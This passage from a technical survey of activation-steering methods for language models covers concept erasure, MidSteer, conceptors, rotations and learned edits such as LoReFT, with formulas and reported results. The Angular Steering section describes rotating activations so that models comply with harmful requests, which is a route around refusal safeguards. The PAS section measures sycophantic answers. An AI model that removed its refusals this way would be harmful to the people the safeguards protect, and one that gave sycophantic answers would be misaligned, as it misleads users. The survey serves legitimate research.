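| LEACE | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.133 (79.5%) |
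| Matching means | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.139 (79.7%) |
| MiMiC | 0.093 (78.5%) | 0.070 (66.0%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

MiMiC reduced the gap most, but its accuracy was one or two points lower than that of the other edits. After MiMiC, about 52% of each biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender label, as expected by chance. In a second test, on sentiment in tweets written in two dialects of American English, matching only the means worked as well as MiMiC. MiMiC's extra condition evidently helps only when the classes differ in shape in a way that affects the task.

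These are tests of classifiers trained on activations. The only test of generated text used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, and edited its last hidden layer at every token. For each prompt, Singh and colleagues sampled 25 continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score among them.

| GPT-2 Large | Average worst toxicity | Share of toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.39 | 25% | 24.7 |
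| Matching means | 0.33 | 16% | 28.0 |
| MiMiC | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 2% | 27.2 |

DExperts, a 2021 method that combines the model's predictions with those of models trained on toxic and non-toxic text, did better on all three measures but requires training those extra models. Singh and colleagues suggest that a mismatch hurt their maps' performance, because they fitted the maps to the last token of whole sentences but applied them at every token. The results are of historical interest and show that covariance can matter, but we can learn little from them about instruction-tuned models.

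### LEACE-Switch and MidSteer: replacing one concept with another

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) keeps LEACE's objective but changes its condition. The aim is to replace one concept with another and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

Their first map, LEACE-Switch, reverses the sign of the covariance between the activation and the label instead of setting it to zero. In the derivation above, the condition becomes Mc = 2c, so the map subtracts twice as much as LEACE. For the worked example,

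A = [[0.6, −1.6], [−0.4, −0.6]]

This swaps the class means (0.4, 0.4) and (−0.4, −0.4). The operator still has rank one for a binary concept, and applying it twice restores the original activation. If the activations have mean zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance, it is the ordinary reflection along the difference of means. Under the same assumptions, LEACE is ordinary ablation, so reflection and ablation are both optimal for whitened data.

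LEACE-Switch assumes that every text belongs to one of two classes, and it always swaps in both directions. This suits a contrast such as formal and casual, but is a poor fit for turning horses into motorcycles, because most texts are about neither and a request for a motorcycle would produce a horse.

MidSteer treats the two concepts separately. Let c₁ be the covariance of the activation with an indicator for the source concept, and c₂ the covariance with an indicator for the target concept. The condition is that after the edit, the source indicator must have the covariance that the target indicator had before: Ac₁ = c₂. The row-by-row minimisation from LEACE now gives

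h' = h + (c₂ − c₁) × [c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁]

The fraction measures how strongly the source concept is present, and the edit moves the activation from source towards target in proportion to that strength. The operator has rank one for one pair of concepts and at most rank l for l pairs. Setting c₂ = 0 gives LEACE, and setting c₂ = −c₁ gives LEACE-Switch. The formula requires c₁ to be non-zero, so the source concept must be linearly correlated with the activations at the chosen layer. With several pairs, the source vectors must also be linearly independent. Each covariance depends on its concept's frequency as well as its mean, so the edit maps the source mean exactly onto the target mean only if the two concepts are equally frequent in the data.

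For example, let Σ = diag(4, 1), c₁ = (0.2, 0.2) and c₂ = (0.4, −0.1). Then

A = [[1.2, 0.8], [−0.3, −0.2]]

This matrix maps c₁ to c₂, so horses become motorcycles. It also leaves c₂ unchanged, which the condition doesn't guarantee. c₂ stays fixed here because c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₂ = 0, meaning the two concepts are perpendicular after whitening. If they were not, the fraction would be nonzero for c₂ and the edit would move c₂ too.

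When the image model SDXL was given prompts for a horse, its images matched "motorcycle" about equally well with either map (68.8 for LEACE-Switch and 68.7 for MidSteer, on a measure of agreement between image and text). When it was given prompts for a motorcycle, that score fell from 70.7 without an edit to 53.3 with LEACE-Switch, but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer. Short stories from Qwen2.5-14B followed the same pattern, with LEACE-Switch putting horses into a story about a motorcycle while MidSteer did not.

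### Toxicity and unrelated concepts

Gaintseva and colleagues also tried to switch language models from toxicity to helpfulness. They used prompts that were already toxic because the models often refused plainer requests for toxic text. A toxicity classifier rated the continuations. To check for side effects, they asked the models for text about sarcasm, politeness, creativity and mathematics, and had a language model rate how well the text conveyed each concept, from 0 to 10.

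Their baseline, "vanilla steering", subtracts β times the activation's component along the difference of means, rather than adding a fixed vector. The component is measured from the origin, so β = 1 is ablation and β = 2 is reflection. The table shows results at β = 5 for all three methods.

| Llama-2-7B-chat | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | .371 | .117 | 8.46 |
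| Vanilla steering | .380 | .029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | .346 | .116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | .281 | .117 | 8.48 |

MidSteer reduced toxicity by about a quarter and left the other two scores essentially unchanged. Vanilla steering failed on all three. The comparison supports the full MidSteer formula over an uncentred projection, but it does not separate the effects of whitening, the reference mean and the separate target concept. LEACE-Switch also uses whitening and the reference mean, so its higher toxicity score is some evidence that the separate target concept helps.

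The theorem holds only at β = 1, where MidSteer's toxicity score was .388, slightly worse than no edit. At β = 5, the map moves the source mean five times as far as the condition requires. The theory determined the direction of the edit and how the edit depends on the activation, but the useful strength came from a search, as with an ordinary steering vector.

The advantage also did not carry over to the second language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Its toxicity was .265 without an edit. At β = 5 it was .256 with MidSteer, .244 with LEACE-Switch and .239 with vanilla steering, although vanilla steering again cut helpfulness by more than half and damaged the unrelated concepts. Between β = 1 and β = 3, toxicity was higher with MidSteer than without an edit. The differences are small and do not change steadily with strength, so noise may account for many of them. Both models are also old for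 a 2026 paper, since Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and Qwen2.5 in September 2024.

### Diagonal maps

LEACE, MiMiC and MidSteer all need a d × d covariance matrix, for which Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 samples. Linear-AcT, one of the methods in the 20-turn conversation test of CCS, avoids this by giving each coordinate its own line:

h'ⱼ = aⱼhⱼ + bⱼ

To fit the line for one coordinate, the method sorts the source values and the target values separately, pairs them by rank and applies least squares. For example, source values of 1, 2 and 3 and target values of 10, 4 and 7 become the pairs (1, 4), (2, 7) and (3, 10), which give h' = 3h + 1. In one dimension, pairing by rank is the optimal transport plan. If both sets of values are Gaussian, then as the samples grow, the slope approaches the target standard deviation divided by the source standard deviation, as in MiMiC.

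In Linear-AcT, A is a diagonal matrix with only d entries to fit, but the operator has rank d if every slope differs from 1. Rank and the number of fitted values therefore measure different kinds of complexity. Linear-AcT's operator doesn't mix coordinates even at full rank, while a rank-one operator in MidSteer can mix all of them.

A diagonal map cannot correct a difference in correlations. Suppose two coordinates have variance 1 in both classes, but their correlation is 0.8 in the source and −0.8 in the target. Because the variances match, Linear-AcT only shifts the activations. MiMiC also shrinks them by a factor of 3 along (1, 1) and stretches them by a factor of 3 along (1, −1), which reverses the correlation. The result of a diagonal map also depends on the axes in which the model stores its activations. LinEAS also uses diagonal maps but learns them by gradient descent.

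### Ridge regression on paired activations

If an engineer has pairs of texts, such as the same sentence in English and in French, they can fit a map that predicts the target activation y from the source activation h. Ridge regression minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the matrix:

Σᵢ ‖Ahᵢ + b − yᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖²

The solution is A = S_yh(S_hh + λI)⁻¹ and b = ȳ − Ah̄, where h̄ and ȳ are the means of h and y over the pairs. S_hh is the sum of (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ over the pairs, and S_yh is the sum of (y − ȳ)(h − h̄)ᵀ. Unlike LEACE and MiMiC, which minimise the distance moved, this method minimises the distance to a target.

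The penalty matters because there are usually fewer pairs than dimensions. With 500 independent pairs and d = 4,096, a map fitted without a penalty can match every pair exactly and still fail on new text. But the penalty in the formula pulls A towards zero, and at A = 0 the edit replaces every activation with the mean target activation. For steering, it makes more sense to penalise ‖A − I‖². This is equivalent to predicting the difference y − h from h, and a heavy penalty reduces the edit to adding the mean difference, which is an ordinary steering vector.

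For a one-dimensional example, take the pairs (0, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 7).

| λ | Penalty on A | Penalty on A − I |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | h' = 2.5h + 1.5 | h' = 2.5h + 1.5 |
| 2 | h' = 1.25h + 2.75 | h' = 1.75h + 2.25 |
| Very large | h' = 4 | h' = h + 3 |

When the penalty is on A − I, λ controls how far the edit departs from a fixed shift, and the engineer can choose λ using held-out pairs. With n pairs, A − I has rank at most n − 1, because it is built from n centred differences.

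Regression uses information that MiMiC and Linear-AcT do not, namely which target activation belongs to which source activation, so its map depends on the quality of the pairs. In one dimension with no penalty, the slope is the correlation between h and y multiplied by the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's. If the correlation is 0.5, the edited activations have half the target's standard deviation, and if it is zero, they all land on the target mean. MiMiC would match the target's standard deviation in both cases.

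## Soft projections and rotations within a subspace

Ridge regression can also predict activations from themselves. The penalty then makes the map keep the directions in which the activations are large and shrink the others. Jaeger introduced this map, called a conceptor, in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014). A conceptor can multiply the component along each direction by any factor between 0 and 1, whereas a PCA projector uses only 0 or 1.

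### The conceptor and its aperture

For activations h₁, …, hₙ from texts about a concept, the conceptor is the matrix C that minimises

(1/n) Σ ‖hᵢ − Chᵢ‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²

where ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C. The first term is smallest at C = I and the second at C = 0. The aperture α sets the balance between them. This α is not the steering strength, which papers on conceptors write as β.

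Let R = (1/n) Σ hᵢhᵢᵀ. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives CR − R + α⁻²C = 0, so

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

C has the same eigenvectors as R. Each eigenvalue σ of R is the mean squared component of the activations along its eigenvector. C multiplies an activation's component along that eigenvector by σ / (σ + α⁻²). The table shows this factor for three eigenvalues.

| Aperture α | α⁻² | σ = 9 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.01 |
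|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The factor is one half when σ = α⁻². A wide aperture brings C close to the identity. A narrow one shrinks every direction but increases the relative weight of the strongest ones. The first factor is about twice the second at α = 1 and about eight times the second at α = 0.1. Multiplying the result by β restores its overall size.

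C also removes any component of h that is orthogonal to all n training activations, so with 200 sentences and thousands of dimensions, Ch lies in a subspace of at most 200 dimensions.

### NOT, AND and OR

Jaeger also defined ways to combine conceptors without going back to the activations:

- NOT C = I − C
- C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹
- C₁ OR C₂ = NOT (NOT C₁ AND NOT C₂)

The formula for AND applies only when the inverses exist. OR gives the conceptor for the summed matrix R₁ + R₂, so it amounts to merging the two sets of training data.

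Suppose the conceptors for concepts A and B have the same eigenvectors. A's conceptor keeps the first two directions, and B's keeps the first and third.

| Direction | A | B | NOT B | A AND B | A OR B | A AND NOT B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| B only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

AND keeps a direction only if both conceptors keep it. Without the shared direction, every factor for A AND B would be 0.10 or less, and the combined conceptor would remove nearly everything. By contrast, A AND NOT B removes most of A when A and B overlap heavily.

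### First use in language models

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, were the first to steer language models this way. They ran two older open models, GPT-J 6B and GPT-NeoX 20B, on prompts that demonstrate a simple task, such as giving the antonym of a word. They computed a conceptor C from the last token's activations and applied h' = βCh to activations on prompts with new words. The baseline instead added the mean of the same recorded activations as a steering vector. Mean-centring improves this vector by subtracting the average activation over other text.

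| Accuracy in GPT-J | Addition | Addition, mean-centred | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% |
| Capitalising a word | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Capital of a country | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% |

Conceptors also performed best on every task in GPT-NeoX. The gains are large, but the answers are single words, so the tests do not show whether the edit damages longer text. Postmus and Abreu searched for the best settings at every layer, and conceptors have one more setting to tune than addition, the aperture. The extra tuning probably mattered little, because an aperture of about 0.1 was close to the best in every experiment.

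They then combined conceptors for two tasks with AND, for example to translate a word and give its antonym. On all three combined tasks, this worked better than averaging the two steering vectors. It also beat a vector computed directly from demonstrations of the combined task, but only on the translation and antonym task.

### Training on both poles of a concept

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, built conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression, using 100 contrasting pairs of sentences for each. They pooled the two poles, such as positive and negative sentences, into one set. If m is the overall mean, δ is the difference between the means of the poles and Σ_w is the average covariance within a pole, the pooled matrix is

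R = Σ_w + mmᵀ + ¼δδᵀ

A conceptor trained on one pole lacks the last term, which strengthens the direction of δ. In two Gemma models, the ten leading directions of the pooled sentiment activations contained at least 95% of the squared length of δ, compared with about 10% for either pole alone. The gap was smaller for political leaning and in a Qwen model.

To choose a layer, they proposed the quota, tr(C) / d, which is the average factor by which C multiplies a direction. They compared the quota at each layer with how well linear classifiers could detect the concept there. On five of the six test sets, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.96 in all three models. On the sixth, which concerned clinical depression, it was 0.77 in one model but only 0.15 and 0.07 in the other two. The classifiers did little better than chance at every layer on that set (AUROC between 0.60 and 0.64), so there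 was little variation to predict. The correlation of 0.96 is not very informative either, because it comes from Reddit posts about depression, where the classifiers scored between 0.96 and 0.99 at every layer and almost any layer would have worked.

The quota also depends on the size of the activations, so doubling every activation raises it without making the concept easier to detect. Activations tend to grow with depth, so part of the correlation may reflect depth. The work on SAE features also found that the layers where a concept is easiest to detect need not be the best for steering.

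The trace of C, a soft count of dimensions, shows how much the sample size matters. In the Gemma models it averaged between 196 and 199 for every concept, and the number of sentences limited it to a maximum of 200. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues interpret the small differences as a ranking of the concepts by complexity, from sentiment to depression, but values so close to the maximum are weak evidence of how many dimensions a concept has.

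### Overlap and combined concepts

The overlap score between two concepts' ten leading directions was about 0.19 for sentiment and political leaning, 0.20 for political leaning and depression, and 0.34 for sentiment and depression. Some of this overlap may be unrelated to meaning. Without centring, the leading direction for any concept is likely to be close to the mean activation over ordinary text, and one shared direction out of ten gives an overlap of 0.1.

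To test AND and NOT, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote 300 multiple-choice questions for each of two pairs of concepts. Each question had one option that matched both concepts, two that matched only one, and one that matched neither. The table shows the probability that Gemma-2-2B gave to the intended option.

| Concepts and overlap | Conceptor | No edit | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and sentiment, 0.19 | Politics AND sentiment | 0.26 | 0.32 |
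| Politics and sentiment, 0.19 | Sentiment AND NOT politics | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights, 0.50 | Abortion AND LGBTQ rights | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights, 0.50 | Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | 0.20 | 0.27 |

AND NOT worked for both pairs. In the second pair, it also lowered the probability of the option about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22. AND raised the probability of its target by about the same amount whether the overlap was low or high, but with low overlap the model did not choose the target more often. The geometry therefore gives more support than this test does to the argument that AND needs overlap.

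### Five design choices and the rate of broken text

An engineer can apply a conceptor C to an activation h in two ways. Replacement computes h' = βCh, and interpolation computes h' = (1 − β)h + βCh. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared these rules and four other choices in Gemma-2-2B. They measured the win ratio, the share of prompts for which a classifier scores the steered reply higher on the concept than the unsteered reply. An edit with no consistent effect would score about 0.5.

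| Choice | Options | Median, sentiment | Median, politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to edit | Residual stream / attention output | 0.50 / 0.43 | 0.52 / 0.40 |
| Which tokens | All / last only | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.48 / 0.44 |
| How to combine | Replacement / interpolation | 0.52 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.38 |
| Training activations | Average over tokens / last token | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.46 |
| When to edit | At every step / once | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.42 |

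The combination rule mattered most. The medians are all close to 0.5 or below it, so a typical configuration did not steer towards the concept, and success depended on searching for a good one. The best configuration reached 0.82 on sentiment, but it was selected from many tested on 50 prompts, where chance gives a standard error of about 0.07. In the comparison with addition, conceptors had 63 combinations of aperture and strength to search at each layer, while each additive method had only four strengths.

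A larger, more reliable test used 500 new prompts. On sentiment, conceptors scored 0.68 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.72 in Gemma-2-9B, while the best additive method scored 0.56 and 0.61. On political leaning and depression, conceptors led by 0.02 to 0.09.

The paper also reports that conceptors produced far less broken text, with 13% of configurations degenerate versus 58% for addition. It counts a configuration as degenerate if its replies average more than twice the normal length, which usually means endless repetition. But the 13% is for interpolation, the weaker rule, and the rate for replacement was 38%. The 58% is for adding the mean activation with nothing subtracted. When the mean of neutral sentences was subtracted first, the rate was 30%, lower than for replacement. The rates also depend on which strengths each search included.

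### Can a conceptor do everything that addition can?

Like spectral editing, a conceptor can only rescale what an activation already contains, so it cannot supply what is missing, as addition can. The pooled subspace does contain the mean-difference direction, but this does not show that a conceptor can achieve any effect that addition can, contrary to what Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue.

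Suppose sentiment lies along the first axis, with positive sentiment on the positive side, and C = diag(0.9, 0.5).

| Activation | Add (3, 0) | Replacement, β = 2 | Interpolation, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (5, 1) | (3.6, 1) | (1.84, 0.6) |
| (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.6) |
| (−2, 1) | (1, 1) | (−3.6, 1) | (−1.84, 0.6) |

Addition makes all three activations positive. Under either conceptor rule, the neutral activation stays neutral and the negative one stays negative. Neither rule contains a shift or a preferred sign, so the engineer cannot use it to choose between positive and negative sentiment. The sign has to come from the prompt, though the edit can make the sentiment more prominent.

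The paper's results fit this account. In one sentiment test, the conceptor had a win ratio of 0.76 on positive prompts and 0.48 on negative ones. Adding the difference of means scored 0.64 and 0.16. Subtracting it scored 0.21 and 0.72, so the conceptor did not match the effect of subtraction on negative prompts. In a multiple-choice test on politics, the conceptor raised the share of left-leaning answers from 70% to 84%. When the prompt began by telling the model that it was a Republican, the conceptor raised left-leaning answers from 50% to 54% and right-leaning ones from 44% to 46%, so the model became less neutral without shifting clearly to either side.

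The weaker result on negative prompts may occur because zero on the sentiment axis does not lie between the averages for negative and positive sentences. For example, if negative sentences average 2 and positive ones average 5, doubling the component gives 4 and 10, which moves both towards the positive end. An engineer who wants to steer towards a particular end can add a steering vector v, which gives the affine edit h' = βCh + v.

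### Rotating activations in a plane

Rotation changes an activation's direction without changing its length. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotate activations within one fixed plane. At each layer, they compute the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The difference most similar to the others gives the first axis, b₁. The second axis, b₂, is the first principal component of the differences from all layers, made perpendicular to b₁. They apply the rotation to the normalised activations that enter each attention and MLP block.

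With B = [b₁ b₂], rotation by a fixed angle φ is

h' = (I − BBᵀ + BR_φBᵀ)h

where R_φ is the 2 × 2 rotation matrix. This is a linear edit of rank two. It leaves everything outside the plane unchanged and preserves the length of the part inside, so the activation's total length stays the same.

A fixed rotation moves activations that start at different angles to different angles. To bring them all to the same angle θ, Vu and Nguyen use

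h' = h − BBᵀh + ‖BBᵀh‖(b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

This map is neither linear nor affine, because the amount it adds depends on the length of the activation's component in the plane. For example, the components (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, so a target angle of 0° sends both to (5, 0). The map leaves their sum, (6, 0), unchanged, whereas a linear map would send it to (10, 0).

Dang and Ngo (2026) claim in *Selective Steering* that the target-angle formula does not preserve length. They show that the formula usually changes the activation even at θ = 0, and conclude that its length must have changed. This inference is wrong. Moving (3, 4) to (5, 0), for example, changes the vector but keeps its length at 5.

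### Tests of Angular Steering

Vu and Nguyen tested how well rotation controls refusal in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using angles at 10° intervals around the circle. They mainly used an adaptive version, which rotates an activation only if its component along b₁ is positive. Each model had a range of angles at which it mostly refused harmful requests and an opposite range at which it mostly complied, though the effect was weak in Gemma-2-9B. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

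Scores on general benchmarks stayed mostly stable, except for Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy dropped at rotation angles between 160° and 280°. Without the adaptive rule, both 3B models often wrote incoherent text.

Rotation itself gave almost no advantage over a well-tuned steering vector. When Vu and Nguyen restricted both methods to the plane spanned by the activation and the refusal direction, they scored the same on one measure of compliance in all six models and within two percentage points on another. Rotation was easier to tune because it needs one angle between 0° and 360°, whereas a steering vector needs a strength, with no upper limit, at each layer.

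The choice of plane mattered more. For Qwen2.5-7B, the highest perplexity at any angle was 2.7 in the fixed plane and 33.5 in the plane that contains the activation. This is because the activation lies entirely within the second plane, so a large rotation there changes all of its content, while a rotation in the fixed plane changes only two coordinates.

These tests do not show whether preserving length is useful in itself. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment that could test this by comparing edits that produce the same angle and differ only in length.

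### A later comparison on sycophancy

*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, PAS, with Angular Steering and conceptors. It measures how often three models gave an honest answer when the user had suggested a wrong one. The table shows the largest changes in this rate, in percentage points averaged over nine combinations of model and dataset, and the rank correlation between the strength setting and honesty.

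| Method | Largest rise | Largest fall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular Steering | 2.2 | 11.8 | −0.29 |
| Conceptor | 4.0 | 6.7 | −0.23 |
| Fixed vector | 8.2 | 15.5 | −0.12 |
| Examples in the prompt | 11.7 | 6.3 | 0.46 |
| PAS | 13.5 | 18.0 | 0.92 |

The correlation is an unfair measure for Angular Steering. Behaviour should rise and then fall as the angle goes around the circle, so even perfect control could give a correlation near zero. The small rise in honesty is better evidence that the method is weak, and in Llama-3.1-8B changing the angle had almost no effect.

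PAS is also a scaling method. It measures each activation from a fixed reference point, multiplies the part in a PCA subspace of 100 or 150 dimensions by β², and multiplies the rest by β. Chen and colleagues point out that this edit has no preferred sign either, yet raising β made the models more honest. Their method for choosing layers suggests a reason. In the layer they chose for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of an activation's squared length inside the subspace was larger for honest examples than for sycophantic ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.94. When two poles differ in this share, scaling the subspace can move the model from one towards the other.

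## Learning the subspace and the map by gradient descent

Most of the subspaces and maps described so far come from statistics of activations, such as means, covariances and singular vectors. Those calculations don't measure how the edit changes the model's output. An engineer can instead start with random directions, run the model with the edit in place, measure how far the output is from a goal, and adjust the edit by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed.

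### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace by swapping its contents between two inputs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to test whether a network computes a particular intermediate result, such as whether two objects are the same.

The method runs the model on a base input and a source input, which give activations h and s at the same layer. Let R be a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. The coordinates of the two activations in that subspace are Rh and Rs, and the swap replaces one with the other:

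h' = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

Everything outside the subspace keeps its value from the base input. If the subspace encodes the intermediate result, the model should answer as if that result had come from the source input.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "P and Q". Its two hidden numbers mix P and Q through a rotation of 20°, and it outputs "true" if the hidden numbers add up to more than 1.8. In the table, the base input has P false and Q true, the source input has both true, and the aim is to transfer only P.

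| | Activation | Sum − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20 | False |
| Source | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | True |
| Swap the first number | (0.60, 0.94) | −0.26 | False |
| Swap along (0.94, 0.34) | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | True |

With P changed to true, the answer should be "true". Swapping a single neuron doesn't produce this answer, but swapping along a direction that combines both neurons does. DAS finds such directions by adjusting R until the outputs after many swaps match the predicted ones. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable means that all the interventions have the same effect in the network as in the hypothesised algorithm.

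The engineer has to choose k in advance or try several values. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), avoids this search by learning a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each rotated dimension.

In one experiment, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Swaps in learned subspaces of the first layer reached 100% accuracy, compared with at most 73% for swaps of individual neurons and 50% for chance. In the third layer, no learned subspace exceeded 53%. These accuracies are the best of three runs and were measured on the swaps used for training, so they show that a suitable subspace exists but don't measure how well it generalises.

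### From a swap to LoReFT

A swap needs a source input, which an engineer who wants to steer a model usually does not have. Low-rank linear subspace representation finetuning (LoReFT), introduced in *ReFT* (2024), replaces the source's coordinates Rs with values predicted from the activation itself, Wh + b:

h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

W is a k × d matrix and b has k entries. Because the rows of R are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying both sides by R gives Rh' = Wh + b. The edit therefore sets the coordinates in the subspace to Wh + b and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In the general affine form, the matrix is I + Rᵀ(W − R) and the shift is Rᵀb, so the operator's rank is at most k.

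Several edits from earlier sections are special cases.

| W | b | Resulting edit |
|---|---|---|
| R | Any value | Add the fixed vector Rᵀb |
| 0 | 0 | Ablate the subspace |
| 0 | Any value | Set the coordinates to b |
| −R | 0 | Reverse the sign of every coordinate in the subspace |

The edit can also depend on directions outside the subspace, through W. With d = 3 and k = 1, let R = (1, 0, 0), W = (0, 0, 1) and b = 2. The edit replaces the first coordinate with the third coordinate plus 2, so (1, 5, 2) becomes (4, 5, 2) and (1, 5, −2) becomes (0, 5, −2).

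Training adjusts R, W and b to raise the probability that the frozen model gives each token of the target responses. LoReFT edits the hidden states of only the first few and last few prompt tokens, at chosen layers. It can use one map for all edited tokens in a layer or separate maps for different positions. Unlike most steering vectors, which act on every new token, LoReFT doesn't edit the hidden states of generated tokens directly. Its edits still affect them because the model attends to the edited prompt during generation.

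### DiReFT and the orthogonality constraint

A simpler version, DiReFT, drops the requirement that the rows of R be perpendicular and no longer subtracts the old coordinates:

h' = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

At the same k, DiReFT and LoReFT can express exactly the same edits, even though DiReFT looks less constrained. Setting W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R turns a LoReFT edit into a DiReFT edit. The reverse conversion uses an R with perpendicular, unit-length rows whose span contains the rows of W₂. If T = RW₂ᵀ, then W₂ᵀ = RᵀT, and LoReFT with W = R + TW₁ and shift Tb gives the same edit. With identical layers and positions, any difference in performance must therefore come from how training proceeds.

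### The original tests

The 2024 tests compared both methods with LoRA, which trains low-rank changes to the model's weights. The scores are average accuracies, except for instruction following, which is scored as the percentage of replies that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Test and model | LoReFT | DiReFT | LoRA | Parameters trained, both ReFTs / LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
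| Commonsense, LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 79.0 | 74.7 | 0.031% / 0.826% |
| Commonsense, Llama-3 8B | 86.6 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 0.026% / 0.700% |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 40.6 | 46.9 | 0.031% / 0.826% |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 0.025% / 0.670% |
| Instruction following, Llama-2 7B | 85.6 | 84.9 | 81.5 | 0.0039% / 0.1245% |
| Language understanding, RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 0.014% / 0.225% |

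LoReFT matched or beat LoRA with far fewer parameters on everything except arithmetic, where the model had to write out its reasoning. *ReFT* suggests that this is because the effect of an edit to the prompt fades as the output grows longer. LoReFT's longer training does not explain its commonsense result, since it still scored 79.5 in LLaMA-7B when trained for as many epochs as a LoRA variant. But the LoRA scores came from earlier papers, and all of these models are now old, so the table is mainly of historical interest.

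The ranks were small. The parameter share for LLaMA-7B corresponds to rank k = 8 in all 32 layers. For instruction following, a search over ranks 1 to 6 selected rank 4, and the language understanding tests used rank 1. *ReFT* warns that a higher rank may not improve performance, probably because training converges more slowly, and recommends starting with a rank such as 4.

LoReFT's lead over DiReFT on the reasoning tests is hard to attribute to the orthogonality constraint, because LoReFT edited every layer while the settings search selected rank 16 in eight layers for DiReFT. On instruction following, where the two had the same settings, the gap was only 0.75 points.

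### AxBench's comparison of learned and computed edits

The LoReFT tests measured how well a model learned a task. AxBench measured how well edits introduce a concept into otherwise ordinary replies. It also tested detection, or how well a method recognises texts that contain the concept.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, both instruction-tuned. At each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features. For each concept, a larger model wrote 72 replies that included it, and the model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary replies. They tested detection on new texts, including deliberately difficult ones that used a related word in another sense. They tested each method's steering on 10 instructions per concept.

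The methods fell into three groups:

- Prompting, with an instruction to include the concept.
- Finetuning, which included full finetuning, LoRA and LoReFT.
- Methods that use one direction per concept, including the difference of means, PCA, linear classifiers, SAE features and two kinds of learned vector.

One of the learned vectors was a fixed vector trained to make the replies with the concept more likely. The other, ReFT-r1, was a new method that trains one direction, w, for both detection and steering. The detection value of a token is max(0, wᵀh). During training, the method averages the largest few detection values in the text, multiplies w by that average, and adds the result to every token. If the values are 0, 4, 2 and 1 and the method averages the top two, it adds 3w to all four tokens.

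Prompting gave the best steering scores, followed by finetuning. ReFT-r1 was the only single-direction method that came close to either. The difference of means was among the best methods for detection but did much worse at steering, and SAE features did worse than the difference of means at both tasks. Wu and colleagues concluded that representation steering still lagged behind prompting and finetuning, but that ReFT-r1 showed it could improve.

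This ranking supports learning a direction from the model's output when the goal is to steer. It is weaker evidence about rank, because LoReFT was the only low-rank affine operator in the comparison, and it differs from ReFT-r1 in its training, the tokens it edits, and its number of dimensions. The benchmark also suits prompting, because replies score higher when they include a named concept, and the prompt instructs the model to include it.

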